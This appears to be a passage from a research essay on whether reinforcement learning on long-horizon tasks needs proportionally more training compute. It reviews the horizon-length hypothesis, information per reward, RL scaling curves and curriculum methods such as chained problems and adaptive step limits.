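Forecasters who expect short timelines can point to the top of the table. If most of the training data goes towards learning abilities that any task needs, such as understanding language, a tenfold longer horizon might not even double the data required. Those who expect long timelines can point to the bottom, where the hypothesis is almost exactly right. Months are a very long horizon compared with one token, so the proportional part could easily dominate at that length. The experiment can't be used to work out where it starts to dominate for real work, because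 the sizes of the two parts depend on the task, the model and the level of performance required. Hilton's team didn't know whether the fixed part would be negligible in any realistic task.

The experiment also tested whether a longer horizon changes how the best model size grows with compute. In theory, a longer horizon should multiply the compute at which each model size is best, without changing the exponent. The measured exponents fell from 0.80 at h = 1 to 0.66 at h = 256, which the researchers attribute to not training the larger models for long enough at long horizons. The data therefore roughly fit the prediction of a constant exponent, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the finding about samples.

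The digit experiment may make the problem look harder than it is, because every later reward was irrelevant to the choice that got credit for it, while in a real project some later results do reveal whether an early decision was good. It may also make the problem look easier in another way. A model that guesses at random labels one digit in ten correctly, so it always has some success to learn from, but a model that attempts a month-long project without the necessary skills may never succeed.

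Differences in horizon might also explain why some games need much more training than others. The exponents for the digits at h = 1 and for Dota 2 were similar, but *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* estimates that a model of the same size should train about 2,000 times longer on Dota 2. Hilton's team speculated that the relevant horizon is the delay before feedback on whatever the model is currently learning. This delay could be short while the model learns basic skills and grow later.

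### Measuring the horizon of a real task

*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at Epoch AI, tentatively concluded that forecasters can't use the hypothesis in practice to estimate the compute needed for transformative AI. It found that theory weakly supported the hypothesis and that the experimental evidence was inconclusive.

The hypothesis requires that training data requirements scale with model size by the same exponent across tasks. A task with a longer horizon then needs a fixed multiple of the data that a shorter one needs, at every model size. If the exponents differ, that multiple changes with model size, and no single number can describe the task's horizon.

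The measured exponents vary widely. Hilton's team found that the best model size grows with compute to the power of 0.40 to 0.80, depending on the game or task. This implies data grows with model size to a power between 0.25 and 1.5, while Cotra's central value is 0.8. For a model with her 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, raising this power by 0.1 multiplies the data requirement by about 28 if nothing else in the formula changes.

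The review attributes much of this scatter to measurement error. Earlier scaling experiments on language turned out to have used suboptimal settings, so those on images and other data may have too. The reviewer considered Chinchilla's exponent of 1 the most careful measurement for language, and thought it more than 50% likely to be right in general. But if leading laboratories can get the exponent wrong, measuring the horizon of an unfamiliar task will also be hard.

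Forecasters can estimate a task's horizon by training many models on it and fitting a curve, but few organisations can afford to do this well, and it works only for existing training methods. The other way is to reason about how long feedback takes. The review suggests that running a company could have a horizon up to eight orders of magnitude longer than balancing a pole on one's hand. But running a company mixes quick and slow feedback, so using the longest delay would probably overstate the training required, and nobody knows how to divide the job into parts with known horizons.

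Staged training makes this overestimate worse. Developers can do most of the training on short tasks and use long ones only at the end, or lengthen the tasks as the model improves. The hypothesis describes the data needed to learn a long task directly, which developers have good reason to avoid. *h1* (2025) illustrates how much data staging could save, using a simplified model of tasks with many steps. Training directly on full-length tasks needs batches that grow exponentially with the number of steps, because an unskilled model almost never gets every step right. If the tasks gradually get longer, the total number of samples grows only polynomially under the simplified model's assumptions.

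*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* proposes applying the hypothesis separately to each stage of training, with a horizon of one token for pretraining and a longer one for later RL. This seems more reasonable than using a single horizon for all of training, but the reviewer had not tested it. The proposal also doesn't settle how much long-horizon training a model needs after the short-horizon stages, which was Cotra's main uncertainty. The reviewer suggested keeping her broad range of horizons but giving more weight to the shorter ones, because developers had often managed to turn long problems into short ones.

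### Scaling laws within a single game

Any forecast based on Cotra's formula also assumes that results from small training runs will hold for much larger ones. In October 2026, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this assumption in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, using two games, the space shooter Starpilot and the adventure game Craftax. They fitted curves to runs of up to 10¹⁷ FLOP and used them to predict the results of runs 10 and 100 times larger.

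Within each game, the predictions were good. At ten times the compute, the predicted best model size was 31% too high in Starpilot and 3% too high in Craftax. The team compared models by how often one outscored another on the same levels. Their predictions of these win rates were off by about 6 percentage points at ten times the compute and 11 at a hundred times, where the predictions for both games were too optimistic. The average game score was much harder to predict. The largest Craftax run achieved 54% of the maximum score, compared with a previous record of 20.6%.

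The pattern also broke down for a stretch in Craftax, where a larger model beat a smaller one at 10¹⁴ FLOP, lost to it at 3 × 10¹⁴ and won again at 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues think the rules of the game explain this. Models first learn to fight enemies, which is fairly easy. They later find that entering a dungeon earns more and doesn't require fighting, so they stop fighting and lose the skill. A model that is swapping one skill for another doesn't need extra capacity, so at that point the smaller model has an advantage because it can see more of the game for the same compute.

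The team therefore argued against expecting scaling laws in arbitrary environments. Their evidence is limited, since they tested one algorithm in two games and the overall trend in Craftax still held. They also didn't vary the horizon, so they didn't directly test whether longer tasks need more training. But results can differ even within the same game. Their exponent for the best model size in Starpilot was 0.44, while Hilton's team, using a different algorithm, had found 0.54 for the hard version and 0.65 for the easy one. Data would then grow with model size to a power of about 1.3 in the newer study, and about 0.9 (hard) or 0.5 (easy) in the older one.

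This makes long extrapolations very uncertain in both directions. A forecaster who measures how performance improves on coding problems can reasonably predict the results of somewhat larger runs on similar problems. The same curve is little help in predicting performance at managing a laboratory for a year, where the skills and rewards interact differently. Measuring that task directly would take a huge amount of compute. Zheng and colleagues searched up to 1,372 combinations of compute budget, model size, batch size and learning rate to find good settings for each game. At Cotra's figure of 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, a single year-long attempt by a transformative model would take about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, some 30,000 times as much as the largest training run by Zheng and colleagues.

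## How much a model learns from each delayed reward

The compute a model needs to learn long tasks also depends on how much information it gets from each attempt. In October 2025, Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimated that RL on long tasks gives a model about a millionth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining does.

Ord started with pretraining. GPT-3 had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000, so identifying one token takes about 16 bits. Once a model has learned how common each token is, the next one provides about 11 bits of new information. Late in training, the preceding text makes most tokens fairly predictable, and Ord estimated that each provides about 3 bits. As a check, he compared GPT-4's size with its training data. By his rough figures, its trillion parameters could store 30 trillion bits and it trained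 on 10 trillion tokens, which also comes to 3 bits per token.

When RL scores attempts only as pass or fail, the model gets at most one bit of information per attempt. The first version of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on AIME, an American math competition for school students. Ord concluded that early reasoning models learned from less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. Agent tasks take many more tokens. METR allowed o3 about 16 million per task, including tokens it read, and Ord guessed that it needed to write about a million. Training on such tasks would provide less than 1 bit per million tokens.

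### Why one bit is the ceiling

The result of an attempt is informative only if it was uncertain beforehand. If the chance of success is p, the average information from a pass-or-fail score is:

Bits per attempt = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

If a model succeeds with probability p, a success carries −log₂ p bits of information and a failure carries −log₂(1 − p) bits, so a rare success or failure is very informative. At p = 0.5, either result carries one bit. At any other p, the rarer result carries more than one bit, but the average is below one bit because the more common result carries less.

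In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel compared this with showing the model the right answer, as pretraining does. If the answer is one token long, showing it provides −log₂ p bits.

| Chance of success | Bits from a pass-or-fail score | Bits from seeing the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0002 | 16.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 in 10 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
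| 99 in 100 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The score is the more informative of the two once the model succeeds more than half the time, but the model has to reach that success rate first. Patel assumed that each tenfold improvement in the success rate takes about the same amount of compute. On that assumption, a model that learned by RL alone would spend most of its training in the top rows of the table, where it would learn almost nothing. This is a good reason to pretrain a model before using RL, and to choose tasks it can already do some of the time.

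Ord pointed out that scores also provide little information when a model almost always succeeds. Many practical uses need success rates above 99%, and at that level each score carries less than a tenth of a bit on average.

### Why a few bits can be enough

Ord warned against reading too much into these figures. They are upper limits, and a model may learn much less in either kind of training. Developers can also reward partial success. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could in principle carry 32 bits, although Ord doubted that a model could use more than a few of them. Bits also differ in usefulness, since whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is of little use.

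The difference in value may be very large. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that new methods for training reasoning models let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, $2 million of training after pretraining improves performance as much as $180 million of extra pretraining. The estimate comes from limited data and varies by benchmark, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a millionth of the information gives a millionth of the benefit.

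*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) offers an explicitly speculative explanation for why RL works: every bit in RL is about success at the task, while most of the bits in pretraining help the model predict incidental details of text. Training a model to imitate its own successful attempts gives it a signal at every token, but according to the essay this works less well than RL.

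The essay also points out that RL can produce strong gains in as few as ten model updates. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 8,192 attempts per update, a typical academic setup. Ten such updates would give the model at most 82,000 bits, or about 10 kilobytes.

A model can learn a skill from so little information only if it is already close to having it. RL could not teach a model English from scratch, for example. Developers therefore often add a stage called mid-training, in which the model learns to predict text that resembles the work they want it to do. This is meant to make the model succeed at that work often enough for RL to begin. Mid-training helps with long tasks only if developers can find or generate good examples of them.

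### Whether the gains became narrower

Ord's own explanation for RL's success was that it teaches narrow skills in great depth. DeepMind's early game-playing systems became far better than people at individual Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Pretraining covers every topic people write about, so larger models gained many abilities that nobody had planned. He predicted that models would gain fewer unplanned abilities as developers relied more on RL, and that better scores on the benchmarks developers targeted would be weaker evidence about models' other abilities.

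Cheng and colleagues found some support for this. They used RL to train two models, Alibaba's Qwen (14 billion parameters) and Google's Gemma (12 billion), on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding, but not its performance on every task.

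The experiment is less favourable to Ord's explanation, that the cause is a shortage of information. Training both models to imitate 40,000 worked solutions, which provides a signal at every token, damaged other skills more widely than RL did. The narrow choice of problems therefore seems a more likely cause than the shortage of information. Developers can fix that by training on more kinds of task, though this would still leave out any work they can't score.

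Cheng and colleagues also looked for signs that RL had taught Qwen new methods. For each of 240 questions, they compared 16 answers from before training with 16 from after. The average number of distinct methods per question fell from 3.2 to 2.7, so RL mostly made the model favour methods it already used. But 13% of the later answers used a method that appeared in none of the 16 earlier answers to the same question. Some of those methods might have appeared in a larger sample of answers from before training.

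### How performance grows with RL compute

Later in October 2025, Ord made a second argument, based on OpenAI's published charts. Increasing o1's RL compute a hundredfold had raised its AIME score from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times more RL compute. A chart that extended to o3 showed a similar pattern, with the score rising from 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold. Letting a trained model think for longer raised the score from 20% to 80% with only about 100 times more compute per answer.

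He then estimated that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the gain from one generation of GPT models, each of which had used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the last. This figure is much less certain, because he got it by chaining rough conversion rates between three uses of compute.

The small number of bits per token can't fully explain such slow growth. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining for the same result, a tenfold increase in compute would bring the same improvement in both. For RL to improve less than pretraining does, that ratio has to grow during training. One possible cause is that attempts get longer. DeepSeek's R1 wrote about 500 tokens per answer early in its RL training and about 9,000 later. If length grows in proportion to the number of updates, 100 times more compute allows only ten times more updates.

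Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured the returns directly, in experiments that used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time. (GPUs are the chips that do most AI training.) They found that a model's success rate on new problems of the same kind follows an S-shaped curve:

Gain in success rate = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate before RL, A is the ceiling it approaches, and C is the RL compute used so far. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The team fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000-hour run on an 8-billion-parameter model, and the curve closely matched the second half.

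Their best method had a B of about 2. The formula implies that going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes only four times more compute, compared with Ord's figure of 10,000 times. The two figures aren't directly comparable because Ord looked at absolute scores, partly across successive models, while Khatri and colleagues followed one model on a fixed set of problems until it had learned most of what it could. After that, further progress requires a higher ceiling. A series of steep curves, each with a higher ceiling than the last, could add up to the slow improvement in OpenAI's charts.

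When the team increased the maximum length of an attempt from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, the model learned more slowly at first but had a higher performance ceiling and eventually did better. Delayed rewards therefore made learning less efficient, as the critics of short timelines expect, but the extra compute gave the model an ability that shorter attempts had not. A larger model also had a higher ceiling, and it overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the RL compute.

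Interconnects' *How to scale RL* points out that these curves are less useful to forecasters than the scaling laws for pretraining. Developers have to start a training run before they can predict how it will end. Cheng and colleagues found that even these predictions were reliable only for some mixtures of training problems and some kinds of test.

Companies have published less detail about their largest models. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that its model's success rate on training tasks rose by about the same amount each time the number of RL steps was multiplied by a given factor. Accuracy also rose smoothly on tasks outside the training set. Meta reported RL in steps instead of FLOP, so its results can't test Ord's figure of 10,000.

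### How much of training is now RL

Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times more compute for pretraining than for all later training, according to Epoch AI. RL's share then grew quickly. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pretraining. A chart that xAI presented in July 2025 showed roughly equal amounts of compute for the two in Grok 4.

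*Introducing Composer 1.5*, from the coding company Cursor, describes a model built on the same pretrained model as its predecessor but trained with 20 times more RL. Training after pretraining used more compute than pretraining itself, and the model's coding kept improving on Cursor's internal benchmark.

Estimates for OpenAI's models are much less certain. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) guesses that o3's RL took about as much chip time as GPT-4's pretraining. Ord's illustrative figures put o3's RL at about a tenth of its pretraining. Part of the difficulty is that measuring compute in chip time gives a different answer from measuring it in FLOP. Epoch AI assumes chips run at 5–20% of their peak speed during RL and 15–35% during pretraining, so the same number of FLOP takes longer in RL.

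### Why progress did not slow

In April 2026, Patel offered an essay prize with four questions, one of which asked what the case for a slowdown had missed. That case was that longer tasks mean fewer rewards per FLOP, and that developers had increased RL compute by many orders of magnitude between GPT-4 and o3 and could not soon do so again. Yet progress seemed at least as fast as before. The Dwarkesh Podcast received over 600 essays across the four questions, but none of the three winners had chosen this one.

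One reply is that RL was never the main source of progress. 12 Grams of Carbon's *Why is AI still scaling?* argues that improvements to pretraining contributed far more, and that models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 were big advances because they were built on new pretrained models. There is good evidence that pretraining makes RL more effective. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush found that a coding model that predicted text better before RL also performed better after it.

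But pretraining can't explain gains between models built on the same base. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came from later training. Redwood Research thought o3 probably used the newer GPT-4.1, which it considered only slightly better than GPT-4o. Cursor also improved its model between versions 2 and 2.5 without changing the base by training it longer and on harder tasks.

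Longer tasks may also be worth more, so companies can afford to pay more for each reward. If an AI can do two hours of an engineer's work instead of one, the result might be worth twice as much, which would cover an attempt that cost twice as much. This could explain why companies kept spending, but not how models learned from so few rewards. It is also mostly conjecture, because nobody has published good measurements of how a model's value grows with the length of the tasks it can do. Ord doubted that most users would pay 100 times more per question for a somewhat better answer.

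Goedecke suggests that training on long attempts mainly taught models to persist. That would help with the learning problem, since a general habit may take few bits to learn. He cites an Apple study in which models failed at long versions of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and argues that they could carry out the individual steps but gave up when they saw how many there were. This example shows that persistence can matter, but nobody has shown that it caused the later gains. He also questions whether progress stayed fast, because people find it hard to judge models that are about as capable as they are.

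The explanation with the most direct support is that RL started with very little compute. Suppose pretraining uses 100 units and RL uses one.

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in total from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | |
| 10 | 110 | 1.1 times |
| 100 | 200 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.5 times |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 9.2 times |

The first hundredfold increase in RL compute only doubles total training compute, but the next one multiplies it by about 50. Companies could therefore get the early gains with little added compute, even if RL uses compute inefficiently. The figures for R1-Zero and Grok 4 suggest that the industry moved through the first three rows of the table by mid-2025.

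This gain can happen only once, so if this explanation is right, progress should slow unless something else replaces it. Epoch AI wrote in September 2025 that RL compute could not keep growing at its current pace for much more than a year. Redwood Research had estimated in May 2025 that companies had enough chips for about 30 times more RL than o3 used. Epoch AI cites one estimate that RL compute was growing tenfold every four months, and at that rate companies would have reached the limit in about six months. Growth may have been slower, because Redwood Research thought companies were short of suitable training tasks. Ord expected a clear slowdown only from 2027, so continued progress in 2026 does not refute him. But METR was still recording gains in November 2026, which suggests that early RL, which needed little compute, was not the only cause.

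Better software is the most likely addition. Meta says its new pretraining methods reach the capabilities of Llama 4 Maverick, its previous model, with less than a tenth of the compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* finds that the cost of running a model at a given level of capability falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year. This matters for RL because most RL compute goes towards running the model. Khatri and colleagues found savings in RL itself, for example by letting the model keep writing attempts while its parameters update, so chips are idle less.

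The source of the savings is less clear. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites a finding that five well-known refinements to language models together saved less than a factor of 1.5. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) doubts that models have become much better at learning from a given amount of data. He thinks progress came more from broader and better training data. If so, progress could continue only as long as developers keep finding or making good data for new kinds of work.

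A rough calculation suggests that better algorithms and larger training runs could have offset the extra compute that longer tasks require. When Ord wrote, METR's time horizon was doubling about every seven months, or growing 3.3-fold a year. If training attempts lengthened at that rate, the same compute would yield 3.3 times fewer rewards each year. If longer tasks also needed proportionally more attempts, the compute needed to learn them would grow about 11-fold a year. Redwood Research estimated that better algorithms were equivalent to 4.5 times more compute each year and that training runs would grow 3.5-fold, for a combined increase of about 16-fold.

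That is enough to cover either case, although the 4.5 is a guess that already includes improvements from RL, so the argument is partly circular. The margin also depends on how fast task length grows. If it doubled every four months, the cost would rise 8-fold a year with a constant number of attempts, or 64-fold if the number of attempts grew in proportion to length. If spending on training runs stopped growing, better algorithms alone would cover the 3.3-fold increase but not the 11-fold one.

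## Training methods that shorten the wait for feedback

These estimates for longer tasks assume that a model learns only from the final result. Developers can give it feedback sooner, or teach it on shorter tasks first. In 2020, Cotra listed many of these methods as reasons the effective horizon for transformative AI might be much shorter than her default of months or years. A model could imitate experts, learn from people's ratings of single actions, or build long decisions out of short steps of reasoning. Skills from short tasks might carry over to long ones, or the long-term part of a task might be simple enough to learn from a few examples.

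OpenAI's Dota 2 model learned to play 20-minute games with a horizon of about two minutes, and it may have needed few long examples. Cotra thought it plausible that strategy took up a smaller share of the model's parameters than fast combat did, and so needed less data. The result is less encouraging for work such as running a company, where speed and precision can't make up for a bad plan.

Cotra expected developers to combine these methods. They might start with work that gives natural feedback within hours or days, and find that most habits learned on five-minute tasks carry over to it. Human feedback and demonstrations could then teach the rest. This would take infrastructure and know-how, so she thought a horizon of a few subjective minutes was more plausible for 2030 or 2040 than for 2020. Her forecast left out this trend, although she wrote that a more accurate one would make short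 horizons more likely over time.

### Imitating experts

To train a model by imitation, developers record experts at work and teach the model to predict each next action, much as in pretraining. The model gets feedback on every action, so developers don't have to wait for the outcome. The experts' choices already reflect what they have learned from delayed results.

A model trained by imitation can complete every short task and still fail at longer ones. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) describes a model with 1.7 billion parameters that learned from examples of four-step tasks until it completed all of them, but then completed only 25% of eight-step tasks and no sixteen-step tasks. Its own earlier mistakes were only part of the problem, because when the researchers supplied the correct earlier actions, the model still chose the right action on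 steps after the fourth only 69% of the time in eight-step tasks and 50% in sixteen-step tasks.

Models did learn the longer tasks from examples of the same length, but for a month-long project, an expert would need a month to produce each example. *KLong* (2026) splits such examples into pieces short enough for a model to process. The model first learns to imitate the pieces, then trains with RL under gradually longer time limits. It outperformed strong baselines on very long tasks, but developers still need the expert examples to start training.

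Long examples can also teach bad habits. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), one model solved a task in the text editor Vim in 5 of 8 attempts and took 13 turns on average. A model trained on examples twice as long solved it in 3 of 8 and took 23 turns. On another task, the second model often wrote a working program, then broke it while trying to fix a small formatting flaw. The same persistence helped on tasks that required recovery from errors. Eight attempts are too few to measure the effect well, but the pattern fits Goedecke's conjecture that long training teaches models not to give up, and it suggests that they can become too persistent.

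### Predicting what people will approve of

Developers can also train a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an action. The model learns from people's ratings of a sample of actions and can then score as many new actions as training requires. Cotra compared this with raising small children, who mostly seek immediate approval. Adults approve of homework and toothbrushing because they know the benefits will come years later, so children learn long-term habits from short-term feedback.

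A reward model helps most when judging an action is easier than choosing one, because a small reward model can then learn from a modest number of ratings and train a much larger model. In a talk described in AI Engineer's *Scaling to Long Horizons* (2026), the founders of the company General Reasoning pointed to OpenAI's InstructGPT. Human evaluators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version, trained on human feedback, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

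InstructGPT shows that training on human ratings can make a model's answers more pleasing, but it did not test whether those answers led to good results months later. A reward model can at best learn what its raters believe. Some beliefs about long-term results are well supported, such as the belief that toothbrushing prevents decay, but a manager who rates a new product plan may be guessing whether it will succeed.

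### Scoring parts of an attempt

If developers can check a task partway through, they can give feedback without relying on a prediction of the outcome. A program can reward a software agent for reproducing a bug, then for finding its cause, then for fixing it. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* proposes splitting each attempt into parts that end at such milestones and giving credit within each part. An agent that completes two milestones and fails the third still gets credit for the first two.

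The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) finds that training is moving towards this kind of step-by-step credit as tasks get longer. It also warns that the signals used for training and evaluation may share biases. For example, if a milestone rewards a useless step, a test that uses the same milestone will count it as progress. Somebody also has to know the milestones in advance, which is easier for a bug fix than for an original line of research.

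A critic predicts the final reward from partway through an attempt, without needing predefined milestones. The common alternative is to compare an attempt's final score with the average score of other attempts at the same task. *From Outcomes to Actions* argues that this average can work well for single answers but becomes a poor comparison deep into a long task, because by then each attempt has reached a different situation.

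Critics could also keep training going during very long attempts. Developers often update a model while older versions are still working on tasks, which keeps the chips busy. Chengxi Taylor of General Reasoning reported that her team could normally train on attempts from versions up to eight updates old. If attempts took weeks, training would exceed that limit and have to stop. With a critic, the model can learn from the first part of an attempt before the attempt ends.

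But the critic needs results from some completed attempts to learn which situations lead to success. If no model has finished a similar project, the critic's estimates have little basis. Wei and colleagues' finding that critics biased the updates in all 90 of their comparisons suggests that this weakness matters even in simple tasks. It is therefore easier for a critic to reduce the number of long attempts a model needs than to eliminate the need for them.

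### Solving a task slowly, then learning to do it directly

People often reach long-term decisions through short steps of reasoning. In Cotra's example, a founder decides to sell a company because the offer is probably more than the company is worth. Justifying the price would take many more users, and the founder has no good ideas for finding them. In a method called expert iteration, a model could learn to carry out each step, combine many steps into a decision, and then be trained to give that decision directly. After each round, the model can use its improved judgement as a starting point for longer chains of reasoning.

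DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games using a neural network that suggested moves and a search program that explored what might follow from them. The search usually found better moves than the network alone, so training taught the network to suggest those moves immediately. The next search then began with better suggestions.

Each round helps only if the slow process produces better answers than the model already gives. In a board game, the rules determine exactly which positions can follow and who has won, but there is no such check on the founder's reasoning. If a model wrongly concludes that there is no way to find more users, further training will teach it to reach the wrong decision faster.

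### An experiment that changed only the length

Longer tasks are usually also harder in other ways, so it is hard to tell how much of the difficulty comes from length. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) designed tasks with the same rules and reasoning but different numbers of actions for *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*. For example, a Sudoku puzzle with more empty cells takes more moves but need not require a new technique. Most of the experiments used a 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, according to labindex's *horizon length*. The team checked its findings on a 4-billion-parameter version and on commercial models, including GPT-5-mini.

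Increasing the length alone was enough to destabilise training. WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that training went well on shorter puzzles but collapsed on those with about 20 to 30 empty cells. Kim and colleagues attribute this partly to credit assignment. A model that explores at random is also less likely to complete a long sequence correctly, so it rarely finds a success to learn from.

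The team then tried two kinds of horizon reduction, which means changing a task or its training so that each scored attempt is shorter. The first let the model fill several cells per turn, which worked better when the model chose how many to fill than when the number was fixed. The second divided the puzzle into subgoals and rewarded the model for completing each three-by-three block.

Both changes made training more stable and improved performance, and *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports benefits in Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. When the researchers artificially lengthened the horizon again, training eventually collapsed, which is strong evidence that the horizon's length had caused the instability.

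The models could also solve longer puzzles than those they had trained on, an ability Kim and colleagues call horizon generalization. WisPaper reports that a model trained on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells could solve puzzles with 45. But the model did not learn to solve puzzles that required a new technique.

Earlier theoretical work helps explain this limit. According to *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, success on nearby goals should extend to distant ones if a model pursuing a distant goal acts as it would if it were pursuing a waypoint on the route. Sudoku suits this approach because each correctly filled cell is a waypoint. In a research project, choosing the waypoints may be the hardest part.

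Changing the learning method solves only part of the problem. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) applied evolution strategies to Sudoku puzzles that took at least 5, 10 or 15 steps. As in the work by Salimans and colleagues, the method avoids the noise that each additional action adds, but the reward was still harder to learn from on longer puzzles.

### Chaining short problems into long ones

*h1* tested a curriculum of gradually longer training tasks built from existing problems. It linked arithmetic word problems at about sixth-grade level so that the answer to one became a number in the next. For example, a babysitter's earnings in one problem might determine the price of a wallet in the next. The model got a reward only if its final answer was correct.

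Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five. Each stage used 200 examples and 200 updates. They compared this with other ways of using the same compute, and tested every version on chains of up to eight problems.

| Training | 1 problem | 2 problems | 3 problems | 5 problems | 8 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 3.6% | 0% |
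| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Random mix of lengths | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradually longer chains | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 9.8% | 2.2% |

Training on chains of five problems from the start gave the model almost no successes to learn from, and it got worse at solving the chains. Training on single problems barely helped with chains either. This counts against the simplest argument for short-horizon training, that a model that masters the parts can also do the whole task. The researchers think long chains also require separate skills, such as keeping track of earlier results.

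The gradual curriculum seems to have taught some of those skills. Even with 128 tries at each, the trained model solved more chains of six to eight problems than the original did. Its score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after ordinary RL on single problems. On logic puzzles unrelated to the training, its score rose from 22.9% to 47.1%, although the model got slightly worse at geometry. *R-Horizon* (2025) also chained existing problems for RL, and found that models became better at dividing their reasoning among the problems.

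In the theoretical part of *h1*, the strength of the training signal depends on the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success. A model that initially gets each step right half the time completes a 10-step task once in 1,024 attempts and a 20-step task about once in a million, so doubling the length requires about a thousand times as many attempts per update. With a curriculum, the model masters the earlier steps before it trains on a new one, so doubling the length only doubles the number of attempts per update. This assumes that the model doesn't forget earlier skills and has a reasonable chance of getting each new step right at first.

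By the same calculation, rewarding each correct step has no large advantage over a curriculum. A model that rarely gets past the third step learns little about the tenth, even if a program could score the tenth step. With either method, the model has to learn the early steps before the later ones.

The researchers also tested a curriculum with fewer long examples and more short ones. When the shift was mild, the model did as well as before but needed more total training compute. Short examples can thus replace some long ones when long ones are scarce.

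### Adapting the length to the model's skill

A curriculum also needs a rule for when to lengthen the attempts. *Elastic Horizon* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) bases the limit on steps per attempt on the model's recent successes. It finds the number of steps that 90% of the last 100 successful attempts stayed within, and adds 10 to get a target. It then moves the current limit a tenth of the way towards that target, so the limit can fall as well as rise. If the limit is 15 and 90% of successes took 22 steps or fewer, the target is 32 and the new limit is 16.7.

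The team tested this on AppWorld, which simulates nine everyday services such as Gmail and Spotify, and on BFCL, which tests whether a model can use software functions over several turns. The table gives average success rates for Qwen models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters.

| Limit during training | AppWorld, 7B | AppWorld, 14B | BFCL, 7B | BFCL, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 steps | 21.5% | 56.6% | 66.9% | 68.8% |
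| 50 steps | 31.1% | 65.8% | 60.4% | 64.1% |
| Raised in stages from 15 to 50 | 37.3% | 60.1% | 55.8% | 70.5% |
| Raised steadily from 10 to 50 | 36.2% | 67.5% | 69.1% | 70.2% |
| Adapted to the model | 39.5% | 77.9% | 71.6% | 73.6% |

A fixed limit of 50 steps beat a limit of 15 on AppWorld but did worse on BFCL, where it made the smaller model's training unstable. In separate AppWorld runs with fixed limits, the smaller model's score, based on the best of eight attempts, rose from about 17% at 10 steps to 60% at 30. Limits between 30 and 60 gave similar results, though the longer attempts used more compute. The adaptive method settled within this range whether it started at 10 steps or 50, and at one point in training it used 25% fewer tokens per update than a fixed limit.

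Zhang and colleagues' method avoids running attempts for longer than the task requires, but it can't shorten a task that takes 500 steps. It also relies on measuring successful attempts, so it keeps the starting limit when they are rare, as they would be early in training on very difficult work.

### The distance to month-long work

Training directly on long tasks is clearly difficult, since it failed on Kim and colleagues' puzzles and on the chains of five in *h1*. Developers can reduce the difficulty when a task divides into known parts and a program can check the parts or the final answer. All of these experiments met both conditions, and nearly all used models far smaller than those leading companies sell.

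They also used much shorter tasks than the ones in dispute. The longest Sudoku puzzles had 45 empty cells, the longest chains contained eight school problems, and the agents in *Elastic Horizon* mostly worked within 50 steps. An engineer who took one action a minute would take 9,600 actions in a 160-hour working month, about 200 times as many.

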